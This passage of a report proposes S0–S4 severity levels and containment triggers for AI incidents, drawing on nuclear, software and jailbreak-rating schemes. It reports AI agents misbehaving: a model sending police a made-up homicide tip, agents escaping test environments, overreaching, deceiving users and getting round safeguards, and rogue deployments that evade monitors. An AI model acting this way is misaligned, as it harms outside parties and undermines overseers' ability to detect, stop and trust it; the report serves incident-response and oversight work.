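# Severity Levels for AI Incidents and the Triggers That Force Containment

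## What counts as an AI incident and what a severity level is for

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit that someone set on the system. An organisation gives each incident a severity level, which determines who takes charge and how drastic the response should be. The scale in this report has five levels, from S0 (least serious) to S4 (most serious). A hard trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets a minimum level and starts a named containment action without further debate. Containment means stopping an incident from continuing or spreading, and it ranges from removing one permission to halting every copy of a model.

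A 2026 case shows why grading is hard. Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller language models, had to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a police tip form, and the model filled it in. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Philadelphia police said that the tip, dated 18 July, was flagged as spam and never forwarded for investigation.

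The severity of this incident depends on what you grade. Someone who grades by outcome would put it near the bottom, since a spam filter caught the message and no detective spent time on it. Someone who grades by the act would rate it higher, because invented evidence in a murder case was sent to real police. Someone responsible for oversight will mostly care how long it went undetected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) puts the detection in late September, about ten weeks after the incident. Other incidents may also have gone unnoticed in that time.

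The official verdicts split along similar lines. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip together with several other cases and calls their real-world impact "minimal". The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the White House described the same batch as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". These parties measure different things, though they seem to agree about what happened. An organisation that doesn't decide beforehand which of these things count will have the same argument during every incident.

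### Harm, or a broken limit

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led to injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated people's rights or damaged property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet.

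A test based on whether harm has occurred can be hard to apply. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI news, concerns agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) that got out of the environments meant to hold them. The summary mentions breaches at two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal, yet the entry is labelled a "hazard" on the ground that no harm had occurred. Software generated both the summary and the label, and the OECD says the monitor's contents are not its official view, so the entry is poor evidence of how a person there would classify the event. It still shows where a harm test becomes unclear, because a company that finds a stranger's agent in its systems has to spend money working out what the agent touched, even if it touched nothing.

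Three US agencies took another route in October 2026: NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), which writes technical standards; the NSA (National Security Agency), an intelligence service; and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), which helps defend civilian networks. The agencies' test is whether an agent broke its operator's limits. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator bounds the task or keeps humans in oversight. It makes no difference whether anyone outside the operator feels the effect. (The agencies write "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent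 executive order tells federal bodies to use in place of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov explains.)

The definition depends heavily on the words "significant" and "implicit". It sets no threshold for "significant". It counts breaches of implicit policies as well as explicit ones, and the police tip shows why that matters. Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid filling in and sending ordinary forms. The model arguably stayed within those explicit rules. It still broke an implicit one, since nobody should need to write down that a test agent mustn't make up evidence for the police. The drawback of including implicit limits is that operators can decide after the event what their policy had been, and choose whichever version suits them.

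The agencies also define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one, such as when an agent tries to get into a system and is blocked. The OECD's term "hazard" is broader because it also covers an agent that has already escaped but has not yet hurt anyone. Hoefer argues that near misses should be recorded separately because a series of them can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident reveals what failed once. That seems right, so a severity scale needs to include events that caused no harm.

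### Why an injected prompt is an instruction

An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide a line of text in a web page, and an agent that reads the page might take the line for an order and email out a customer list. Nobody at the company wanted the email sent, but under the definition the agent acted on instructions, because the attacker gave them. NIST, NSA and CISA treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way, and count neither prompt injection nor such a backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident.

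A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An earlier NIST presentation similarly distinguished AI "as the object" of an attack from AI "as the subject" that causes harm. An event can be both kinds of incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without direction from anyone. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine it should have left alone has caused a control incident without any intrusion.

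The cause of the incident also affects the response. After an injection, responders look for the attacker and fix the vulnerability. If the agent departed from its task unprompted, they suspect every other copy of the model, because each copy runs on the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and may do the same thing in the same situation.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot for the many businesses that use agents built by someone else. This criticism of the definition is only half fair, since injection attacks already have a name and established responses under cybersecurity. But it is a valid warning for anyone building a severity scale. Losing a customer list is just as harmful whether or not an attacker caused it, and in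 the first hour the responders probably can't tell whether the agent read a page containing malicious instructions. The scale used here therefore grades both kinds of event and doesn't lower the severity when an attacker was responsible.

The table applies the two tests to some invented cases.

| Event | Harm test (OECD) | Broken-limit test (NIST, NSA and CISA) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and touches nothing outside | Hazard | Control incident |
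| An agent tries to leave and a firewall stops it | Hazard | Near miss, or an incident if the attempt itself defeated a control |
| A web page with hidden text makes an agent leak customer files | Incident | Cybersecurity incident only |
| A chatbot gives a wrong dose and a patient falls ill | Incident | Neither: no agent broke a limit |

The definition of an AI incident at the start uses "or" because an organisation that adopted only one column would miss events it clearly should handle.

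### What severity leaves out

People routinely fold three other quantities into severity, and the grade gets worse each time.

Severity measures how bad an incident is, regardless of how likely it was. Risk registers multiply how bad an event would be by how probable it is, which makes sense for future events, but an incident has already happened. Whether it will recur or grow is still uncertain and is a legitimate question about the incident, but the rarity of such incidents doesn't make this one less severe.

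Urgency is how fast things get worse if nobody acts. By the time anyone found the false homicide tip, the run had long since ended and there was little left to stop. The incident was therefore less urgent than it would have been in July, but no less severe. Conversely, an agent that still holds a working password to a live system is urgent even if it has done no damage. Responders need to know both severity and urgency, which are hard to convey in a single number.

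The third is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers set thresholds for skills such as hacking or biology, and test each model against them. A threshold applies to a model whatever it is doing, while a severity level rates a particular event, and a modest model can cause a severe one. The two are easy to confuse because both kinds of scheme use words like "high" and "critical". A model's abilities can still be a good reason for escalation, which means raising the event to a higher level and so to people with more authority and stronger measures. When a very capable system escapes its limits, it might do a wider range of things next. But an organisation that sets severity by the model's capability alone will overreact to incidents involving its most capable models and underreact to the rest.

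### Two jobs for a scale

Nuclear power has two well-known scales, and they do different work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 so that governments could tell the public, in comparable terms, how bad an event had been. The scale runs from 0, for events without safety significance, to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", with each step meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island is a level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are level 7. The scale also covers near misses, since an event that harmed nobody can still reach level 3 if it left too few safety barriers in place.

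A retrospective severity grade would be a terrible tool for deciding whether to evacuate. At Fukushima, the Japanese authorities ordered the first evacuation on the night of 11 March 2011. They gave the accident a provisional rating of 4 on 12 March, raised it to 5 on 18 March, and raised it to 7 only on 12 April. The delay was not a mistake, because a retrospective grade is meant to be assigned once the facts are known.

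US nuclear plants use a separate set of emergency classes for the response itself: unusual event, alert, site area emergency, and general emergency. Operators tie each class to conditions they can observe, such as instrument readings or the loss of a named safety system. The federal regulator expects them to declare the class within fifteen minutes of the indications being available, even if they don't know why a reading is high. A plant can enter a site area emergency before it releases any radiation because the class reflects what may happen next, and the declaration starts preparations that would be useless after a release.

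The two jobs conflict. A grade for the public record should be accurate, so it helps to wait, but a grade that guides the response is needed before anyone understands the event. That early grade will sometimes be too high, and this has to be acceptable. If staff expect the press to report their first-hour grade as the final judgement, they will be tempted to grade too low. This report uses S0 to S4 to guide the response, so the levels are provisional, and a final grade can follow the investigation.

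Most existing severity scales for AI are designed for the public record. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates reported incidents on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in each of thirteen categories of harm. A language model assigns the ratings from reports in a public database, and according to the tracker, it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. The ratings are useful for spotting trends, but they can't help the person on call during an incident, because there is no report yet for the model to rate.

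### SEV levels and faults that come and go

That person probably already has a scale, because software companies have used "SEV" levels for years. A SEV1 is typically an outage that affects most customers and requires waking people up at once. A SEV2 might be the loss of one important feature, and a SEV3 might be a nuisance that can wait until morning. The level determines who gets called, how fast they must answer and whether someone takes formal command. AI developers are software companies, so it is natural for them to use the same kind of scale.

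The scale used here runs in the opposite direction from most SEV schemes, in which a lower number is worse and some firms reserve SEV0 for catastrophes. Here, S0 is the least severe level. An engineer used to the other convention could alert the whole company to a trivial S0 incident or, much worse, ignore a severe S4 one. Anyone who adopts a rising scale should print a word describing the severity beside each number.

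A deeper mismatch is that the SEV routine works best on stable faults. For example, when a page fails to load, an engineer reproduces the failure, someone rolls back the last change, and the page loads again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a NIST workshop held in May 2026, notes that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand. An engineer who repeats the task a hundred times will see nothing wrong about nine times in ten, and would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the service handles a million runs a day, the same fault occurs about a thousand times a day. Engineers usually lower a software ticket's priority when they can't reproduce the fault, but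 that result means very little for an AI incident like this one.

The usual measure for SEV levels, the share of customers affected, fails for the same reason. The false tip would get a very low severity because it came from one run of one test.

The workshop report concludes that response life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who can't observe why a system acted as it did may fail to grasp how far an incident reaches, and may then suspend far more than they need to.

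### No common standard yet

There appears to be no published standard that grades AI incidents from S0 to S4. NIST, NSA and CISA come closest to officially requesting one. They advise organisations to establish severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, and they list "Incident Severity Scores" among their areas for future work. Participants at the May workshop also discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, announces the workshop report. An update of NIST's general incident-response guidance is still to come.

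The scale used here combines parts of existing systems and has no official standing. It takes its rising numbers from the nuclear event scale and its reliance on observable conditions from the emergency classes. The link between a level and the people called in comes from software on-call practice. An organisation could reasonably use four or six levels, or name them differently, but it would still have to decide what moves an event from one level to the next.

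## The dimensions of severity and how they are combined

An event can deserve a higher severity level for at least seven reasons: it did harm, it could have done harm, it spread, nobody can undo it, the agent went far beyond its task, the agent hid what it did, or the operator no longer controls the agent. A grader has to decide which of these to score and how to combine the scores into one level. The combining rule matters because a bad one can put a disaster near the bottom of the scale.

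*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) considered 27 candidate dimensions, drawn from AI regulation, incident databases and older schemes in fields such as public health and finance. It kept nine, merged nine into others and rejected nine. Its question was which AI incidents call for an international response, which is narrower than how serious an incident is, but several of its reasons apply to any severity scale. It rejected intent because responders can rarely establish it early on, and because health authorities raise the same alarm over an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. It rejected the number of people affected as a separate dimension because the harm grade already includes it, so scoring both would count the same people twice.

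They also rejected the time an incident takes to come to light, which they regard as a property of the monitoring. The false homicide tip went unnoticed for ten weeks, which in their view counts against Anthropic's monitoring but doesn't make the tip itself any worse. This seems right for a severity grade, because any extra damage an agent does during a long delay will show up in the other scores.

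### Harm done and harm avoided

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's harm scale originated in Mylius (2025). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* took ten categories of harm from a taxonomy by CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University) and set criteria for five levels in each. The categories cover injury and death, financial loss, damage to property, infrastructure and the environment, breaches of privacy, toxic content, discrimination, violations of people's rights, and harm to democratic norms. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

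MIT FutureTech, a research group, used the ten-category version to survey experts on the likely harm from 24 AI risks. Four of the columns show how this version works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or brief local disruption | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
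| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Regional disruption, up to failure of a critical service | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional to national collapse | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Continental to global collapse | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

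The upper limit of each money band up to level 4 is a hundred times that of the band below. A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between levels 4 and 5, presumably by oversight. The casualty bands are less regular, since level 4 runs from about a hundred people to a million. The bands are meant to rank harm across a whole society, so a retailer with a customer-service chatbot would put nearly all its incidents in the bottom two levels. It would have to redraw the bands before they could help its on-call staff.

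Numbers make the grades easier to check, but some categories rely mostly on wording. Under toxic content, for example, the lowest level extends to "moderately offensive" material and the next begins at "highly offensive". Mylius spot-checked the language model that assigns the ratings and found that roughly 20 per cent of incidents may have received a grade one or two points away from a human grader's, where two points is the difference between Minor and Severe. There was more disagreement in the categories that rely on wording.

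A more basic problem for the person on call is that the scale measures only reported harm. The lowest grade, Negligible, includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question, so an agent that breaks out of its test environment and touches nothing gets that grade in all thirteen categories.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes an early version of CSET's taxonomy, which had a single field for overall severity and counted harm that "nearly occurred" together with harm that did. Annotators marked 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as severe, and left 16 as unclear. This gave near misses a severity grade, but a reader who sees "moderate" can't tell whether the harm actually occurred.

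Scoring actual and potential harm separately avoids that. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which are keys that let software act on someone's account. Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm at level 2 or 3 and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 or 5. The gap between the scores shows how much the limited harm depended on who found the hole.

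Possible harm is hard to bound because someone can always imagine a worse outcome. One workable limit is to consider only what the agent could have done with the access it held on the systems it reached. An agent with a read-only copy of a price list then scores low even if the underlying model is highly capable, and an agent with credentials for a payroll system scores high even if it only looked around.

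### Spread and reversibility

Cybersecurity and finance have ways to measure spread. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre ranks cyber incidents from 1 to 5 on factors such as affected population and financial impact (IT Brew, 2025). The European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance use thresholds that a bank can check in its own records. According to a summary by Gomez and colleagues, these include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration above 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and a cost above €100,000.

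Thresholds like these suit an outage, where the harm is that customers can't log in. For an agent, a responder would also want to count the machines it reached, the accounts it used and the other copies of the model doing the same job. Each of these can grow while the number of affected customers stays at zero. Some harms are widespread but too small in each case for any single event to register, and these require monitoring how often they occur instead of grading individual events.

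Another weakness of head counts is that they treat everyone affected alike. A chatbot that reinforces a delusion does far more damage to a user with psychosis than to a teenager trying to provoke it. Gomez and colleagues propose raising an incident's grade when the people affected are especially vulnerable. They point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but don't use the results to grade incidents.

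The same paper has the most usable scheme for grading reversibility. It splits the question into four layers, which a grader takes in order: whether anyone can contain the event, whether the operator can restore control, whether engineers can restore the technical systems, and whether society can get back to where it was. Suppose an agent emails a company's customer list to strangers. An engineer can stop the agent within minutes and withdraw its passwords soon afterwards, and the database was never damaged. But the fourth layer can't be restored, because nobody can make the strangers forget what they read. A deleted database, by contrast, can look catastrophic at first but turn out to be recoverable from the previous night's backup.

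Health, finance and cybersecurity schemes all take account of reversibility, but Gomez and colleagues found no AI scheme that had yet made it a separate criterion. The omission is strange because reversibility is one of the few things a responder can often establish in the first hour, for example by checking whether there is a backup.

### How far the agent went, and what it hid

The dimensions so far would also suit incidents with no AI agent involved, such as a burst pipe or a software bug. But an agent can act on its own initiative, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a rubric for this. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a catalogue of cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, each scored on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Examples in METR's *Progress Report*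 (2026) include breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), getting round safeguards, and acquiring resources the agent wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done, such as lying to users, erasing evidence, or choosing a method because it was less likely to be detected.

METR divides each axis into four tiers, based on the level of oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the act. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring. In the highest tier, it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier based on how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same overreach and how hard it would have been to discover the deception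 reliably.

Tying severity tiers to oversight is useful because it helps responders decide how to look for further cases. If only an active investigation could have caught what the agent did, routine alarms won't catch the next case either, so someone needs to start looking for it.

As of mid-June 2026, the catalogue held 44 incidents. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived to some degree. In 5, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so, according to METR, routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if anyone had applied it.

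The last finding is the reassuring one, but the logs held up in these 44 cases partly because the agents weren't good enough at attacking them. The counts also predate July 2026, so they leave out the false homicide tip and everything after it. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents. An agent that successfully erased its traces would be the least likely to appear in a catalogue like this. METR tested the defences more directly by having one of its researchers act in place of a model inside Anthropic. METR says the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, though monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

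The counts also can't serve as rates. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own evaluations, where staff found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the ones that seemed most interesting. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 come from public documents, and 21 of those are from Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with new models. Anthropic's share mostly reflects how much it publishes, and a company that disclosed nothing would appear to have no incidents. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the remaining cases more informative, but public accounts often give so little detail that the grading involves some guesswork. Another problem is that the model that did the fine grading was also the agent in seven of the incidents.

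METR's definition of overreach requires that the agent *knowingly* exceeded its scope, while Gomez and colleagues rejected intent as a criterion because it is too hard to establish in time. Each position suits its purpose. METR studies transcripts without time pressure and wants to learn what agents are inclined to do. A responder in the middle of an incident can see that an agent used a password nobody had given it, but may need days to work out whether the agent understood that the password was off limits. For a response grade, it is better to score the safeguards the agent got past and leave what it knew to the investigation.

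### Whether the operator still has control

Control and overreach are different dimensions, though they are easy to confuse. An agent may go far beyond its task while an engineer watches and can stop it with one command, and an agent with an ordinary fault may be running on a customer's machine that nobody at the developer can reach. A grader can score control by asking what it would take to stop the agent now: a single command, a hurried effort by several teams, help from another company, or something nobody knows how to do.

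METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in early 2026, agents inside the big developers plausibly had the means and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

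A severity grade should include control because, while an agent is out of reach, all the other scores are only lower bounds. The agent may be doing more harm, spreading further and covering its tracks during the grading itself. A grade that ignores control therefore describes the incident only as of the last log entry. Regaining control doesn't undo any harm, but it stops the agent from raising the other scores further.

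### Why averages fail

Suppose an agent copies itself to a server its operator can't reach, and does nothing else. A grader scores four dimensions from 1 to 4 and gives it 1 for harm done, 4 for loss of control, 1 for spread and 1 for concealment. Averaging the scores gives 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75, which rounds to level 2, so the incident goes into a queue for the morning. Taking the maximum gives level 4, which means waking up the head of the company.

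| Harm, control, spread, concealment | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 1, 1 | 1.75, rounds to 2 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging lets low scores dilute a high one, and the problem gets worse as an organisation adds more dimensions. On the MIT scale, an incident at level 5 in one category and level 1 in the other twelve would average 17 ÷ 13, or about 1.3, which rounds to level 1, Negligible.

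Averaging also treats the steps between levels as equal, but the scores are only ranks. A 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. In the first two rows of the table, the incident with four 2s is slightly worse by average (2 against 1.75). Now suppose each level is ten times as bad as the one before, and relabel the four levels as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The incident with four 2s now averages 100, and the other averages 2,507.5. The order has reversed even though the incidents and the descriptions of the levels are the same, so the ranking depends on the choice of labels and isn't a measure of severity.

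Averages are more defensible when the inputs are real quantities. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that it ignores its safeguards. Its formula combines the share of vendors affected (weighted 0.25), the share of models affected (0.15), the share of subjects the jailbreak works on (0.3) and the average quality of the output (0.3). In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and gives output of 80 per cent quality scores 6.95 out of 10. Averaging is valid here because the inputs are true proportions, so 60 per cent of vendors is twice 30 per cent. The weights are still a matter of opinion, and dilution remains, since a jailbreak that can't be adapted to any other subject can still score as high as 7.

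### Adding scores with a floor and a ceiling

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It is a useful example of a combining rule whose designers saw the dilution problem coming. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a grader gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

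- **Capability gain** is what the attacker can now do that existing tools don't already allow. A 0 means no improvement, and a 3 means that the model performs about as it would without safeguards.
- **Capability scope** is how many kinds of attack the same trick opens up, from one specific action or target to at least two unrelated categories.
- **Ease of deployment** runs from a trick that an expert must steer throughout to one that a novice can use to run an automated attack.
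- **Ease of discovery** runs from a trick that takes great expense or special access to find to one that anybody can look up.

The grader adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on that rating. Consider a jailbreak that gets a model to help overload a website, which attackers can already pay criminals to do. It might score 0 for gain and 3 on each of the other three dimensions, for a total of 9 out of 12, near the top. Because the gain is 0, the ceiling keeps the jailbreak at the lowest rating, and the ordinary processes for platform abuse deal with it. Conversely, a large gain keeps the rating up even if the jailbreak is hard to find.

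Adding scores works better here than for incidents because the danger from a jailbreak behaves roughly like a product: what each attacker gains, times the range of attacks, times the number of people able to carry them out. If each step on a scale multiplies the danger by some factor, adding steps multiplies the underlying quantities, just as adding the exponents of 10² and 10³ gives 10⁵. A product is zero if any factor is zero, and the ceiling has the same effect. Anthropic makes the multiplication explicit in a similar draft from July 2026. It also sums four scores, describes the resulting levels as exponential, and stops scoring if the capability gain is zero.

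The harms from an incident add rather than multiply. If a leak of customer files also costs the company money, the total harm is the harm of the leak plus the financial loss, and the leak itself is just as bad if the company loses nothing.

The two drafts also measure gain against whatever tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021 would have scored high, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for ranking which jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be wrong for rating incidents. If an agent wipes someone's files, the harm is the same whether or not other tools could have wiped them. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity should follow from its consequences, such as unauthorised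 access, and not from the jailbreak technique alone.

The Forum's framework is a first version. It is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

### Maximum, matrix or floor

The simplest alternative is to take the maximum, as MIT FutureTech told its experts to do when a risk could cause several types of harm. If harms add up and the scale is steep, this works well because the largest harm makes up nearly all of the total. For example, if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, scores of 1, 4, 1 and 1 stand for 10 + 10,000 + 10 + 10 = 10,030, which is still level 4 in practice.

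Gomez and colleagues tested ten incidents against a scale of this kind and found two that reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. In one, people used the Grok model to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. They object that the scale has no rule for combining several 3s into a 4. But on a scale with hundredfold steps, several 3s usually shouldn't make a 4. For example, three losses of $30 million come to $90 million, which is still level 3. The more serious fault they found is that none of the level descriptions covered distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. A category for psychological harm, which the MIT tracker now has, should help more than a rule for adding up 3s. The tracker also has a separate view listing incidents with moderate or high scores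 in several categories, so readers can at least find them.

Taking the maximum avoids the arithmetic of averages, but it still means comparing levels across categories. Under the MIT criteria, a software failure that costs $150 million and hurts nobody reaches level 4 for financial loss, while a fire that kills 60 people and does $20 million of damage reaches level 3 for both casualties and property. The maximum therefore ranks the software failure as more severe than the fire. Mylius says he does not claim the levels are equivalent across categories, but anyone who takes the maximum assumes that they are. An organisation that wants to use this rule has to align the categories deliberately, which includes stating how much money it thinks is as bad as a death, and most organisations would rather not do that.

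The maximum is also sensitive to mistakes. If seven dimensions all truly sit at level 2 and a grader has a one-in-ten chance of scoring each of them a level too high, at least one score will be wrong about half the time (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52), which raises the grade to 3. The average would almost always still round to 2. Each added dimension makes an inflated maximum more likely.

A matrix replaces the formula with a lookup table. METR's chart, which plots four tiers of overreach against four of deception, comes close to one. METR marks the regions where incidents approached what a minimal rogue deployment would have required. In a full matrix, somebody decides in advance what each of the sixteen cells means. They could decide, for example, that moderate overreach with heavy concealment is worse than heavy overreach in plain view, which no average or maximum could express. The drawback is size,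 since three dimensions at four levels need 64 cells and all seven need 16,384. In practice a matrix has two axes, and the other five dimensions don't affect the grade.

A floor gives an event at least a certain level if a stated condition holds, whatever the other scores are. Anthropic's jailbreak draft has a floor of this kind, in which the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level that staff may raise but never lower. Anthropic's listed reasons for raising it include a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon and one that becomes much more dangerous when combined with other open findings. Floors need no arithmetic or common unit across dimensions, and someone who is tired or under pressure can apply them. But they cover only the conditions that somebody thought of beforehand, so a new kind of incident may meet none of them and get the lowest level by default, unless someone notices and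 raises it.

The scale in this report uses floors, or minimum severity levels. Each dimension can set a floor, and the event takes the highest one. Judgement may raise the resulting grade but not lower it. Taking the highest floor tends to grade events too high, which is tolerable in a provisional grade that guides the response. Applying the rule requires a clear line between judgement and fact. If the engineers find that the agent never left its test environment and the alarm came from a misread log, the condition was never met and its floor no longer applies. If the agent did leave, the floor still applies even when a manager feels that the agent probably meant no harm.

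## Criteria for each level from S0 to S4

The times and job titles in this illustrative scale would suit a company of a few hundred people that runs its own agents. The time allowed runs from the first alarm to the first response, not to the end of the incident. The level names do not include "high" or "critical" because developers already use those words for capability thresholds.

| Level | Entry criteria (any one is enough) | First response | Time allowed | In charge |
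|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 Deviation | Ordinary controls stopped a departure from the task, with no effect beyond the task | Log it and look for repeats | Weekly review | The team that runs the system |
| S1 Minor | An overstep or minor harm, reversible and inside the operator's own systems | Undo it and narrow the permission | One working day | Team lead |
| S2 Moderate | A bypassed control, or limited real harm, still confined and reversible | Pause the agent and others on the same job | One hour | On-call incident commander |
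| S3 Major | An unauthorised effect on outside systems or people, evasion of a monitor, or serious or spreading harm | Stop the agent, pause similar ones, contact the outside party | 15 minutes | Senior commander, with security and legal staff |
| S4 Emergency | Control lost or in doubt, or mass or irreversible harm | Halt every copy that might be involved | At once, automatically where possible | Chief executive or a named deputy |

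An event that meets criteria at several levels is assigned the highest of them. NIST, NSA and CISA mention that severity could depend on the uninstructed actions themselves and on the degree of impact on internal or external systems. The scale uses both factors, and one criterion separating S2 from S3 is whether the event extends beyond the operator's own systems.

Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* also ties levels to response times. It has four levels, numbered in the opposite direction, so P0 is the most severe. P0 is for an agent that has caused harm or is causing it, and requires a response within an hour. P1 is for a bypassed policy that could lead to harm (four hours), P2 for odd behaviour without confirmed harm (a day), and P3 for a configuration problem (a week). The P1 examples include a kill switch that fails, which is hard to defend because the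 workflow's next step for a P1 is to use the kill switch. Microsoft ranks confirmed harm above lost control, whereas here an agent that staff can't stop is an S4 even if it has harmed nobody.

### S0: Deviation

Suppose an agent summarising sales figures tries to open the payroll folder. The file system denies access, and the agent goes back to the sales figures. Nobody needs to respond immediately. The system logs the attempt, and the team that runs the agent reads the log at the end of the week.

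Most events should be graded S0, and they are worth recording. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) discuss systems that probe what they can access and what they can do unnoticed, without crossing a line. They think this probing may be the most important early warning of a loss of control, yet incident databases leave it out because it harms nobody. They also report that the OECD merged near misses into its wider category of hazards because experts couldn't reliably tell them apart from other harmless events. S0 avoids that problem because a grader only has to know that a control stopped the attempt, not how close it came to succeeding.

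The team should grade a group of related S0s as one event, much as the EU's digital resilience rules require banks to check every month whether small incidents with the same apparent root cause add up to a major one over six months. If one agent tries to open the payroll folder forty times in a night, a reviewer should grade that as at least an S1, and higher if the agent changed its method each time. Some attempts are alarming enough to deserve a higher minimum level even when a control stops them, and the organisation should put these on its list of hard triggers.

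### S1: Minor

An agent clearing out old test files also deletes a neighboring folder that a colleague still needed. Its instructions named only the first folder, but its permissions covered both, so it didn't bypass any access controls. The colleague restores the files from a backup in ten minutes. The team lead then has one working day to narrow the permission.

Ordinary mistakes with small consequences belong here too, such as an internal assistant that tells staff the wrong holiday allowance until someone corrects it.

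An event counts as reversible once someone has reversed it or checked that the backup exists and opens. Until then, the grader doesn't know whether it is reversible and should use the higher level.

### S2: Moderate

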